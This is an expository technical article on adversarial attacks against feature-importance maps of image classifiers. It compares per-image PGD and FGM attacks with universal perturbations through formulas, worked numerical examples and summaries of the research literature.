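# Per-image PGD and FGM attacks on feature-importance explanations, compared with universal attacks

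## Importance maps, and what it means to attack them

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "sunflower" or "trailer truck". Today it is usually a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps whose numerical settings come from training on labelled pictures. The label doesn't show which part of the picture led to it, so researchers use importance maps to show this. An importance map (also called a saliency or attribution map) scores each pixel by its influence on the classifier's output. A heat map of these scores over a photograph of a truck should be bright on the truck and dark on the sky.

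These maps are easy to disturb. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, showed that changes too small to see can move the high scores to quite different pixels while the label stays the same. They computed each change for one image. Oskouie and Farnia (2022), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Susceptible to Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for a single fixed change, which they named a universal perturbation for interpretation (UPI), that would disturb the maps of most images. An attacker who uses one fixed change does much less work and needs less information, but how much weaker this makes the attack is an open question.

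### Class scores and maps

An image is a list $x$ of $d$ numbers, with one number per pixel in greyscale or three in colour. For every class $c$, the network computes a class score $S_c(x)$, and the predicted label is the class with the highest score. A final softmax step usually turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, but most maps use the scores from before that step. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) gave a reason for this choice in a related technique: the probability of a class can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall.

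The same paper applied the simplest kind of map to deep networks. Suppose first that the score were linear, $S_c(x) = w \cdot x + b$. The size of the weight $w_i$ would then tell us how much pixel $i$ counts. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any given image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that approximation are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels. A large derivative marks a pixel where a slight change in brightness moves the score a lot. With $c$ as the predicted class, the simple gradient map is

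$$I_{SG}(x) = \frac{\nabla_x S_c(x)}{\lVert \nabla_x S_c(x) \rVert_1}$$

where the L1 norm in the denominator is the sum of the absolute values of all the derivatives. Ghorbani and colleagues normalise in this way so that an attack has to shift importance from some pixels to others. Doubling every derivative leaves the normalised map as it was.

Ghorbani and colleagues take the absolute value of each derivative, while Oskouie and Farnia keep the sign. This choice affects the measured change in a map. If a pixel's score goes from 0.2 to −0.2, the signed map changes by 0.4 at that pixel, but the absolute map does not change there.

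The simple gradient takes only one backward pass through the network, but it can miss inputs that affect the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with the function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the derivative is zero, so the simple gradient assigns no importance to the only input, even though increasing that input from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

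Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference image $x'$ (often plain black) to the input, and multiplies the average by the difference between the two:

$$G_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\bigl(x' + \alpha (x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha, \qquad I_{IG}(x) = \frac{G(x)}{\lVert G(x) \rVert_1}$$

In the one-variable example with reference 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full rise in the output. In general, the unnormalised scores $G_i$ add up to the difference between the output at the image and the output at the reference, a property called completeness. L1 normalisation removes this property and keeps only each pixel's relative share. In practice, a sum over evenly spaced points on the line replaces the integral;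 Ghorbani and colleagues used 100 points.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, built a coarser map from the network's last convolutional layer. This layer outputs a stack of small grids, each with high values where some visual pattern occurs in the image. Grad-CAM weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to its cells, adds the weighted grids together and sets negative totals to zero. For common networks of the time, the resulting map had 14 × 14 cells.

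### The attack as a constrained maximisation

A perturbation $\delta$ is a list of $d$ numbers that the attacker adds to the image. The attacker wants the map to change as much as possible while the perturbation stays small:

$$\max_{\delta}\; D\bigl(I(x),\, I(x+\delta)\bigr) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon$$

Here $D$ is some measure of the difference between two maps, and $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. Ghorbani and colleagues impose a second constraint, which other papers leave out:

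$$\text{label}(x + \delta) = \text{label}(x)$$

The second constraint matters because the map explains the score of the *predicted* class. For example, a classifier labels a photograph of a cat beside a dog as "cat", and the map is bright on the cat. If a perturbation flips the label to "dog", the map now explains the score for "dog" and should be bright on the dog. The attacker has broken the classifier, but the map may still be correct even though it has changed completely. Selvaraju and colleagues show a photograph like this, for which the Grad-CAM maps for the two classes cover different animals. They also found that fine-grained gradient pictures look nearly identical across classes, so for those maps a flipped label may account for less of the visible change.

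When an attack leaves the predicted label unchanged, the user can't attribute the new map to a new prediction and has no warning that something is wrong. Ghorbani and colleagues give the example of a classifier that judges a pathology slide malignant. A doctor who uses the map to decide where to take a biopsy could choose the wrong spot, even though the altered image looks the same and still gets the correct diagnosis.

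Oskouie and Farnia maximise the change in the map without requiring the label to stay the same. They attacked MobileNet, a compact network, on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Their per-image attack on the simple gradient changed the label of 92.64% of the images. The average change in the map therefore combines disturbed explanations of the old label with possibly sound explanations of a new one.

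Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Robustness* that an unchanged label is not enough, because the score behind it can still drop sharply, and a map that reflects the drop may be working correctly. They would count two images as similar only if the predicted class's score is also nearly the same for both. Closeness in pixels is a poor guide to closeness in score. In one of their examples, random noise between −0.05 and 0.05 on each pixel led the classifier to mislabel about half of the noisy copies, and noise up to 0.06 raised that to 85%. The objection applies less to Ghorbani and colleagues, who report that their attacks did not significantly change the classifier's confidence. *eXIAA* (2025), a more recent attack on explanations, tracks changes in both the confidence and the map.

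The simple gradient measures how sensitive the network is at one exact input. An attack changes that input slightly, and Ghorbani and colleagues stress that the gradient measures the sensitivity correctly both before and after the change. The fault lies in the network, whose sensitivities change abruptly between two images that a person cannot tell apart. A successful attack on the explanation therefore does not imply an error in the formula for the map.

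### Measuring the perturbation

Two norms are in common use for the budget. The L∞ norm of a perturbation is its largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Consider a grey image of four pixels with brightness from 0 to 255, and three perturbations of it:

| Perturbation | L∞ norm | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| (3, −4, 0, 0) | 4 | 5 |
| (4, −4, 4, 4) | 4 | 8 |
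| (0, 5, 0, 0) | 5 | 5 |

An L∞ budget of 4 allows the first two perturbations but not the third, while an L2 budget of 5 allows the first and third. An attacker can therefore change every pixel slightly under an L∞ budget, or change a few pixels a lot under an L2 budget.

An attack budget means little without its norm and pixel scale. The gap between the L∞ and L2 norms grows with image size, because changing each of $d$ values by $\varepsilon$ gives an L∞ norm of $\varepsilon$ but an L2 norm of $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so an L∞ budget of 8 permits an L2 norm of up to about 3,100. Many papers also divide brightness by 255, which turns a budget of 8 into roughly 0.031.

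Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation for why such small changes can affect class scores. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, an attacker who changes each input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by $\varepsilon m n$. The effect grows with the number of pixels, while the L∞ norm of the change stays at $\varepsilon$. This explanation is not enough for importance maps, because the gradient of a linear score is the same everywhere and no perturbation can alter it. An attack on the simple gradient therefore works only where the network is nonlinear.

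### Measuring the change in the map

Three measures of $D$ recur in the literature. Take a map of five pixels, before and after an attack:

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| After | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

*Top-k overlap* is the share of the $k$ highest-scoring pixels that remain among the $k$ highest after the attack. With $k = 2$, the top pixels are 1 and 2 before the attack and 2 and 4 after it. Only pixel 2 is in both pairs, so the overlap is 50%. Ghorbani and colleagues used $k = 1000$ on real photographs.

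*Rank correlation* compares the whole ordering of the pixels. Spearman's version ranks the pixels in both maps, takes the difference $r_i$ between each pixel's two ranks, and computes $1 - 6\sum r_i^2 / \bigl(n(n^2-1)\bigr)$ for $n$ pixels without ties. If the ranks of five pixels change from 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 to 4, 1, 5, 2, 3, the squared differences add up to 22 and the correlation is 1 − 132/120 = −0.10. Identical orderings give 1, and unrelated ones give about 0.

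The *dissimilarity score*, which Oskouie and Farnia use, works on the values themselves:

$$\frac{\lVert I(x) - I(x+\delta) \rVert_2}{\lVert I(x) \rVert_2}$$

In the example, the numerator is √0.165 ≈ 0.406 and the denominator is √0.285 ≈ 0.534, so the score is 0.76. A score of zero means no change. Two maps with equal L2 norms and no important pixel in common score √2, or about 1.41. The score has no fixed upper limit. A strong attack makes this score high and the other two low.

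The measures can disagree badly. Suppose a map of (0.90, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01) becomes (0.90, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04). The explanation is essentially the same, since the first pixel dominates both maps, and the dissimilarity score is only 0.05. But the rank correlation falls to 0 because the four negligible pixels have changed order. Real maps contain thousands of such pixels. Kiourti and colleagues repeat a warning from earlier work that ranking measures can penalise changes unfairly in this way.

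*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, gives a second reason for care. It cites a study in which different methods explained the same prediction, without any attack, and the median Spearman correlation between the explanations was below 0.5. A correlation of 0.5 after an attack is thus no worse than what a user might get by switching methods.

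The dissimilarity score also depends on whether the maps are signed or absolute. At each pixel, two signed importance scores differ by at least as much as their absolute values do, while the norm of the original map is the same either way. The dissimilarity score is therefore never lower for signed maps than for absolute maps, and it can be much higher. Random noise also changes the maps, so each dissimilarity score needs to be compared with a random baseline, which is the change that noise of the same size produces.

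### One perturbation per image, or one for all

The two standard per-image attacks began as ways to change labels. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method, the original form of the fast gradient method (FGM), which uses the whole budget in a single gradient step. With a budget of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, it made a simple classifier of handwritten digits mislabel 99.9% of the test images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued for projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many smaller steps and returns to the allowed budget after each. They treated both methods as ways to maximise the classifier's loss (its penalty for wrong answers) over all permitted perturbations. The same methods attack importance maps when they maximise $D$ instead of the loss.

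Either way, the attacker has to start again for each new image. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016; published at the CVPR computer vision conference in 2017) showed that this is often unnecessary for attacks on labels. The aim is to find one vector $v$, within a fixed budget, that changes the label of most natural images when added to them. The algorithm goes through a set of sample images. Whenever the current $v$ fails to change an image's label, the algorithm adds the smallest extra push that would do so, then shrinks the result back into the budget.

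The perturbations were limited to an L∞ norm of 10 or an L2 norm of 2,000, each about 4% of the norm of a typical image. Perturbations computed from 10,000 sample images under the L∞ limit changed between 77.8% and 93.7% of labels, depending on the network, across 50,000 images not used in the computation. Such a vector is called a universal adversarial perturbation (UAP). A UPI applies the same idea to importance maps instead of labels.

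The two kinds of attacker need different information. The per-image attacker must have the exact image and the model. This is a white-box attack in the terms of *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks in computer vision, because the attacker knows the network's architecture and all its parameters and can compute gradients through it. To attack a map, the attacker must also know which kind of map the user will look at, because the method follows that map's gradient.

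The universal attacker also needs the model and the type of map, but can compute the perturbation in advance from sample images and never has to see the image under attack. The attack itself then only requires adding the perturbation to the image. Oskouie and Farnia have in mind situations where the input is hidden from the attacker, or where it changes too fast, as in a live video feed, for a fresh optimisation on every frame.

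An attacker may not even need access to the exact model being attacked. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed a perturbation on VGG-19 that changed more than 53% of labels on each of the five other networks they tried. The attacker doesn't need many sample images either. A perturbation they computed from only 500 images, fewer than one for each of the 1,000 classes, still changed over 30% of the labels that GoogLeNet gave to unseen images. Both results concern labels, and a perturbation that transfers well between networks for labels may not do so for importance maps.

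## How PGD and FGM compute a perturbation for one image

No formula gives the best perturbation for an image, so an attacker has to search for it. Ghorbani and colleagues search with a form of PGD.

### The iterative algorithm

The search needs a quantity whose gradient points towards a larger change in the map. Top-k overlap and rank correlation can't play this role, because they depend only on the order of the pixels. A tiny change to the image usually leaves that order alone, so the gradient is zero. Ghorbani and colleagues replace them with three smoother objectives:

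- The *top-k* objective is minus the total score of the $k$ pixels that ranked highest in the original map. Raising it drains importance from those pixels.
- The *mass-center* objective is the distance between the map's old and new centres of mass. The centre of mass is the average pixel position, weighted by importance.
- The *targeted* objective is the total score inside a region that the attacker picks, such as a cloud above a truck.

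The five-pixel map from the previous section shows how they behave. It changed from (0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05) to (0.10, 0.35, 0.05, 0.30, 0.20). Suppose the pixels stand in a row at positions 1 to 5, and the target region is pixel 4:

| Objective | Formula | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, $k=2$ | $-\sum_{i \in B} I(\tilde{x})_i$ | −0.70 | −0.45 |
| Mass-center | $\lVert C(\tilde{x}) - C(x) \rVert_2$ | 0 | 1.05 |
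| Targeted | $\sum_{i \in A} I(\tilde{x})_i$ | 0.10 | 0.30 |

Here $\tilde{x}$ is the perturbed image, $B$ is the set of original top pixels, $A$ is the target region, and $C$ is the centre of mass, which moves from position 2.10 to 3.15.

With an objective $D$ chosen, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Start from the original image, $x^0 = x$.
2. Compute the gradient of $D$ with respect to every pixel, keep only its sign, and move each pixel by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in that direction: $x^{p} = x^{p-1} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\bigl(\nabla D(x^{p-1})\bigr)$.
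3. Clip any pixel that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value back to the edge of the budget.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for $P$ rounds. Then look back over all $P$ images and return the one with the largest $D$ among those that still get the original label.

Ghorbani and colleagues used $P = 300$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. With a budget of 8, a pixel that starts at 100 and always moves upwards reaches 108 after 16 rounds, and clipping stops it from going higher. The remaining rounds can still change the direction in which a pixel moves, since the best direction for one pixel depends on the current values of the others.

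The label matters only in step 4. The gradient in step 2 ignores it, so the search can wander across a decision boundary and spend many rounds on images that the attacker will have to discard. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, build the constraint into the search instead. They choose a complete target map $h^t$, which can come from a different photograph, and minimise

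$$\lVert h(\tilde{x}) - h^t \rVert^2 + \gamma\, \lVert g(\tilde{x}) - g(x) \rVert^2$$

where $h$ is the map, $g$ is the network's vector of outputs and $\gamma$ sets the balance between the two terms. The second term penalises any drift in the outputs at every step, so it protects the confidence as well as the label.

The smooth objectives can also rise without any change in the measures that researchers report. If the example map had become (0.25, 0.24, 0.17, 0.17, 0.17), the top-2 objective would have risen from −0.70 to −0.49, but the same two pixels would still rank highest. In *Certified Interpretability Robustness for Class Activation Mapping*, Gu, Weng and colleagues (2023) address this by maximizing the same top-k objective but changing the last step to return the image whose map shares the fewest top pixels with the original.

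### Steps under an L2 budget, and the one-step attack

The signed step suits an L∞ budget. In a linear approximation around the current image, a perturbation $\delta$ raises the objective by $g \cdot \delta$, where $g$ now stands for the gradient of $D$. An L∞ budget lets every pixel change by up to $\varepsilon$, so the best $\delta$ is $\varepsilon\,\text{sign}(g)$. Under an L2 budget, the best $\delta$ is $\varepsilon g / \lVert g \rVert_2$, which changes each pixel in proportion to its gradient. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, give both formulas for attacks on labels.

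If $g = (6, -3, 2)$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the L∞ step is (1, −1, 1), with a predicted gain of 11. The L2 step is about (0.86, −0.43, 0.29), with a predicted gain of 7.

FGM stops after one such step. In the L2 version of PGD, each step and the projection that follows it are:

$$\delta \leftarrow \delta + \alpha \frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert_2}, \qquad \delta \leftarrow \frac{\delta}{\max\{1,\ \lVert \delta \rVert_2/\varepsilon\}}$$

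If $\delta = (3, -4)$ and the L2 budget is 2.5, the perturbation's length of 5 is twice the budget, so the projection halves both entries to give $(1.5, -2)$. This preserves the perturbation's direction, whereas L∞ clipping limits each pixel's change separately and can alter the direction.

Oskouie and Farnia use this projection in their algorithm for a shared perturbation, with the squared L2 distance between maps as the objective. The algorithm becomes a per-image L2 attack when applied to a single image, although it doesn't divide the gradient by its length before each step. Their per-image runs used 150 iterations and a step size of 0.5. They give no separate procedure for their per-image FGM, so its starting point is unknown.

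In the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2020) write that iterative attacks on labels are more effective than one-shot attacks but need more computation. Each step needs even more computation when the attack targets a map, because the map is itself a gradient and the attacker has to differentiate it. For integrated gradients with 100 points on the line, a 300-step attack involves 30,000 gradients of the class score, and the attacker has to differentiate through all of them.

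### Two places where the gradient vanishes

Most image classifiers of the period use the ReLU function, $\max(0, z)$, as the nonlinear step between layers. Its slope is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive inputs. As long as no unit switches between the two, the network is a linear function of the image and the simple gradient does not change. The map is therefore piecewise constant and jumps only when a unit switches.

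For the score $\max(0, x_1 - 0.5) + 2\max(0, x_2 - 0.5)$ with $x_2 = 0.8$, the normalised map is (0, 1) when $x_1$ is below 0.5 and (1/3, 2/3) when it is above. An attacker at $x_1 = 0.49$ is 0.01 away from a large change in the map, but the derivative of the map there is zero, so the attacker can't find the change by following it. Label attacks avoid this problem because they follow the slope of the loss, which is generally not zero in a ReLU network.

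Ghorbani and colleagues and Dombrowski and colleagues get round it with the same substitution. While computing the attack, they replace ReLU with a smooth curve called softplus:

$$\text{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\bigl(1 + e^{\beta z}\bigr)$$

The substitute network only has to give a useful direction for changing the image. Both groups then tested the finished images on the original ReLU network and found that they changed its feature-importance maps.

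A larger $\beta$ makes the softplus network a closer approximation of the real one, but it also confines the second derivative, which the attack needs, to a narrower band around the kink at $z = 0$. At the kink, softplus exceeds ReLU by $\log 2 / \beta$, which is 0.069 for $\beta = 10$ and 0.0069 for $\beta = 100$. For a unit whose input is 0.1 away from the kink, the second derivative is about 1.97 at $\beta = 10$ and only 0.0045 at $\beta = 100$. Dombrowski and colleagues raise $\beta$ from 10 to 100 during the attack, which improved their results slightly. For DenseNet-121, a deeper network, they had to use 30 to 300, because lower values produced maps unlike those of the ReLU version.

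The difficulty is only partial for some other maps. The formula for integrated gradients includes the difference between the image and the reference, which varies smoothly with the image. The class activation maps that Gu and colleagues attack are weighted sums of the last convolutional layer's outputs. In a ReLU network, these maps are piecewise linear, so their derivatives are not necessarily zero, but Gu and colleagues still replace ReLU with softplus.

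Even with a smooth network, an implementation that starts from the original image, as the printed algorithm does, needs a small offset before the first step. The squared distance between the original and perturbed maps is zero when $\delta = 0$ and can't be negative, so $\delta = 0$ is a minimum and the gradient there is zero. FGM would take a step of zero length, and PGD would never leave the original image. The mass-center objective uses the unsquared distance, which has a sharp point at zero and therefore no derivative there.

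Oskouie and Farnia start from Gaussian noise much smaller than the budget and add fresh noise of the same size at every step. Miyato and colleagues' virtual adversarial training teaches a classifier to give stable outputs around each training image, so it needs the perturbation that most changes the class probabilities. The divergence between the old and new probabilities is also zero, with zero slope, at the unperturbed image, so this method starts from a random direction too.

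Alternatively, an attacker can choose an objective that isn't a distance. The top-k and targeted objectives are sums of map scores, and the unperturbed image is usually not a minimum of either, so FGM can use them without a random start.

### How a perturbation moves the gradient

Ghorbani and colleagues explain the fragility of maps through the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the class score. Its entry $H_{ij}$ is the rate at which the derivative for pixel $i$ changes as pixel $j$ changes. For a small perturbation,

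$$\nabla S(x + \delta) - \nabla S(x) \approx H\delta$$

A linear score has $H = 0$. The simplest case with a nonzero Hessian is a single layer, $S = q(w \cdot x)$, where $q$ is a smooth nonlinear function. Its gradient is $q'(w \cdot x)\,w$ and its Hessian is $q''(w \cdot x)\,w w^\top$. Dividing the change in each derivative by its original value gives

$$\frac{(H\delta)_i}{(\nabla S)_i} = \frac{q''(w \cdot x)}{q'(w \cdot x)}\; w \cdot \delta$$

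An L∞ attacker chooses $\delta = \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(w)$, so $w \cdot \delta$ equals $\varepsilon$ times the L1 norm of $w$. Ghorbani and colleagues assume that training keeps the L2 norm of $w$ roughly fixed regardless of image size. If the L2 norm is 1 and all $d$ weights are equal in magnitude, the L1 norm is $\sqrt{d}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $q''/q' = 1$, each derivative changes by about 10% for 100 inputs and by about 100% for 10,000 inputs.

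The growth with dimension in the example depends on the L∞ budget. Under an L2 budget, the best perturbation is $\varepsilon w / \lVert w \rVert_2$, which makes $w \cdot \delta$ equal to $\varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_2$ for any number of pixels.

The other, more serious limit is that the relative change is the same for every pixel, so normalisation cancels it. The gradient always points along $w$, and the normalised map stays at $w / \lVert w \rVert_1$. The one-layer model shows how raw sensitivities can grow, but an attack would not change its normalised map. Importance can shift between pixels only if the network combines several units that respond differently to the perturbation.

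Ghorbani and colleagues analyse such a network, with score $S = \sum_j v_j\, q(w_j \cdot x)$ and orthogonal weight vectors $w_j$. The L2 perturbation that most changes the gradient points along the weight vector of one hidden unit, the one with the largest $|v_j\, q''(w_j \cdot x)|\, \lVert w_j \rVert_2^2$. The perturbation that most changes the score points along the sum of all the weight vectors, each weighted by $v_j\, q'(w_j \cdot x)$. These two directions are the same in the one-layer model but generally differ here.

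The direction that changes the gradient fastest can be far from the direction of the gradient itself. Suppose each of two pixels feeds its own softplus unit with $\beta = 10$, and the output weights are 1 and 4. The first unit has an input of 0, where its slope is 0.5 and its second derivative is 2.5. The second has an input of 1, where its slope is almost 1 and its second derivative almost 0. The gradient of the score is then about (0.5, 4), but it changes fastest along (1, 0), which is 83 degrees away. Raising the first pixel by 0.1 increases that pixel's derivative by 46% but the score by only 0.06. Raising the second pixel by 0.1 adds 0.4 to the score and hardly changes either derivative.

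Ghorbani and colleagues retrained their network with softplus in place of ReLU, then measured the angle between the two directions on 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The directions were often close to perpendicular, which helps to explain how an attack can change a map without changing the label. However, two random directions would typically be within one or two degrees of perpendicular, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. The finding suggests that the two kinds of fragility are largely unrelated, which doesn't require the network to separate them in any special way.

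The angle is also informative only very close to the image. A perturbation that starts at right angles to the score's gradient can still cross a decision boundary by the time it reaches the full budget, and nothing in an attack without a label constraint prevents this.

### Why one step can come close to many

If one gradient step did nearly as well as a hundred, FGM could replace PGD with far less computation. The derivation below gives conditions for this. It is based on an argument about class scores in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019), adapted here to feature-importance maps. The conditions come from a linear approximation, not from experiments.

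Let $J$ be the map's Jacobian, the matrix whose entry $J_{ij}$ is the rate at which the map score of pixel $i$ changes as pixel $j$ changes. For the unnormalised simple gradient, $J$ is the Hessian $H$. Near the original image the map changes by about $J\delta$, so the squared distance and its gradient are

$$D(\delta) \approx \lVert J\delta \rVert_2^2 = \delta^\top J^\top J\, \delta, \qquad \nabla D(\delta) \approx 2J^\top J\, \delta$$

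The gradient is zero at $\delta = 0$, as before. From a small random start $z$, FGM under an L2 budget gives

$$\delta_{\text{FGM}} = \varepsilon\, \frac{J^\top J z}{\lVert J^\top J z \rVert_2}$$

Repeating this step, multiplying by $J^\top J$ and rescaling to length $\varepsilon$ each time, is called power iteration. It is a standard way to find the top singular vector of a matrix, which is the input direction that the matrix stretches most. The starting vector can be written as a sum of singular vectors, $z = \sum_i c_i v_i$, where $J$ stretches $v_i$ by a factor $\sigma_i$. Each step multiplies the part along $v_i$ by $\sigma_i^2$ before rescaling, so the part with the largest factor makes up a growing share of the vector. The limit is $\pm\varepsilon v_1$, the best perturbation under the linear approximation, and it changes the map by $\varepsilon\sigma_1$.

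PGD usually adds a shorter step to the current perturbation instead of replacing it. Before rescaling, a normalised step of size $\alpha$ multiplies the component along $v_i$ by $1 + \alpha\sigma_i^2 / \lVert J^\top J\delta \rVert_2$. The same direction still comes to dominate, but more slowly. Roth and colleagues recover exact power iteration in the limit of very large steps.

In a two-dimensional example, $J$ stretches the first pixel's direction by 3 and the second's by 1, and $\varepsilon = 1$. A random starting perturbation in the direction (0.6, 0.8) would change the map by 1.97 at full length. One gradient step multiplies its entries by 9 and 1, giving (5.4, 0.8), which rescales to (0.989, 0.147). This new perturbation changes the map by 2.97, so FGM's single step achieves 99% of the maximum change of 3 that PGD could reach.

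Two dimensions flatter FGM, however. Suppose instead that there are 10,000 inputs, that $J$ stretches one direction by 3 and that it stretches all the others by 1. A random start typically has only one ten-thousandth of its squared length along the best direction:

| Gradient steps | Change in the map, 2 inputs | Change in the map, 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.97 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2.97 | 1.03 |
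| 2 | 3.00 | 2.04 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 2.98 |

One step now achieves almost nothing, though three are enough. If the map stretches the top direction $r$ times as much as each of the others, then after one step the ratio of the perturbation's squared length along that direction to its squared length along all the others is about $r^4/d$. With 10,000 inputs, FGM reaches 71% of the maximum for $r = 10$ and 97% for $r = 20$. FGM can also do well when the map stretches many directions almost equally, because it then matters little which of them the attack finds.

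Papers on class outputs disagree about whether a single step is enough. *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2015) notes that the approximation improves with each power iteration, provided the starting direction isn't perpendicular to the best one. Miyato and colleagues nevertheless compute the gradient of their training penalty with no more than two pairs of forward and backward passes, which allows only one iteration. Roth and colleagues warn that one iteration does not generally approximate the top singular vector well, and use this to explain why training against FGM protects poorly against iterative attacks.

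Feature-importance maps may be harder for FGM to attack than class scores. With ten classes, the Jacobian of the class scores has at most ten nonzero singular values, so a single step removes everything in the random start that lies outside a ten-dimensional space. A map has as many scores as the image has values, and its Jacobian can have thousands of nonzero singular values. Even so, Oskouie and Farnia's average dissimilarity scores for the simple gradient of VGG-16 on Tiny-ImageNet were nearly equal, at 0.777 for PGD and 0.772 for FGM. They did not measure the singular values of the individual maps' Jacobians, so their results don't establish that power iteration explains the similar scores.

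The approximation can fail because it treats $J$ as constant throughout the budget. Roth and colleagues found that, as the image moves, the last hidden layer of a normally trained network departs from its linear approximation and the largest singular value of its Jacobian grows. FGM uses only the Jacobian near the original image, whereas PGD recomputes the gradient at each step and can exploit sensitivities that appear further out. Their theorem guarantees a constant Jacobian by keeping the budget inside one linear region of a ReLU network. That condition doesn't help with a simple gradient map, which doesn't change inside such a region, so the derivation has to apply to the softplus substitute.

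At larger budgets, the prediction $\lVert J\delta \rVert_2$ also keeps growing, but the distance between two L1-normalised maps cannot exceed 2. Once both attacks have changed the map greatly, they may get similar scores simply because of this limit. If the predicted label flips, the map explains a different class's score, and $J$ contains no information about that score.

The quadratic approximation gives the same value for $\delta$ and $-\delta$, but the true map can respond quite differently to the two, so *Understanding and Improving Virtual Adversarial Training* (2019) recommends testing both signs and keeping the better one. With L∞ budgets, signed steps are no longer equivalent to ordinary power iteration. Roth and colleagues point out that finding the L∞ perturbation that maximises $\lVert J\delta \rVert_2$ is NP-hard, so no known efficient method solves every case, and PGD may find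 only a local maximum.

### Fragility as curvature

Dombrowski and colleagues describe the same sensitivity geometrically. The images that give the predicted class its current score $c$ form a surface of $d - 1$ dimensions, and the gradient at any point is perpendicular to that surface. An attacker who moves along the surface leaves the score unchanged, and the map changes only because the perpendicular direction turns. That direction turns faster where the surface bends more sharply. Keeping the score fixed removes only one of the $d$ directions in which the attacker could move.

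Suppose an image has two pixels and the surface is a circle of radius 0.1. At the circle's rightmost point, the perpendicular is (1, 0), so all the importance lies with the first pixel. A quarter turn round, the perpendicular is (0, 1), so all the importance lies with the second. The two images have the same score and are only 0.14 apart.

On a surface in many dimensions, the bending depends on the direction of travel. The *principal curvatures* measure it along a set of perpendicular directions. If $\lambda_{\max}$ is the one with the largest absolute value anywhere in the neighbourhood, Dombrowski and colleagues prove for a softplus network that

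$$\lVert h(p) - h(p_0) \rVert \le |\lambda_{\max}|\; d_g(p, p_0) \le \beta C\; d_g(p, p_0)$$

Here $h$ is the gradient divided by its L2 norm, $d_g$ is the length of the shortest path along the surface between the images $p$ and $p_0$, and $C$ depends on the network's weights. The theorem assumes that, within the neighbourhood, the surface is connected and the gradient's length never falls below some positive value. In the circle example, the curvature is 1/0.1 = 10 and the path is 0.157 long, so the bound is 1.57. The actual change in $h$ is √2, or about 1.41.

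In the proof, the curvatures along directions within the surface are those of the Hessian $H$ divided by the length of the gradient, up to sign. A map is therefore most fragile where the second derivatives are large and the gradient is small. The bound also measures distance along the surface, and on a folded surface this path can be much longer than the straight line between the two images. Two images that look identical may therefore be far apart along the surface, in which case the bound allows a large change in the map.

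Large curvature permits large changes in the explanation map, but the theorem doesn't prove that every image has a perturbation that reaches the bound. Ghorbani and colleagues derive a related bound from the weights of each layer and call it suggestive, since such bounds are rarely tight. As $\beta$ increases and softplus approaches ReLU, the theorem's bound grows without limit, because the surface of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces that meet at sharp creases, and the map can jump at a crease however short the step across it.

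## What a single shared perturbation can achieve in theory

An attacker who attacks each image separately is free to use the same perturbation every time. The best per-image attack can therefore never be weaker than the best universal attack. To put this exactly, let $B$ be the set of perturbations within the budget, and let $D_i(\delta)$ be the change that $\delta$ causes in the map of image $i$. For any shared perturbation $v$ in $B$,

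$$D_i(v) \le \max_{\delta \in B} D_i(\delta) \quad \text{for every image } i,$$

because $v$ is itself one of the candidates on the right. Averaging over $n$ images gives

$$\max_{v \in B} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n D_i(v) \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \max_{\delta \in B} D_i(\delta)$$

On the left the attacker makes one choice for all the images, and on the right one choice per image.

*Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (Mummadi, Brox and Metzen, 2018) proves the same inequality for a classifier's loss. It also shows that the best shared perturbation does at least as well as no perturbation, since the zero vector is within the budget. For explanation maps, this lower limit is zero. Random noise gives a more useful limit, because the best shared perturbation must do at least as well as the average random vector in $B$. In theory, then, the universal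 optimum lies between the random baseline and the per-image optimum.

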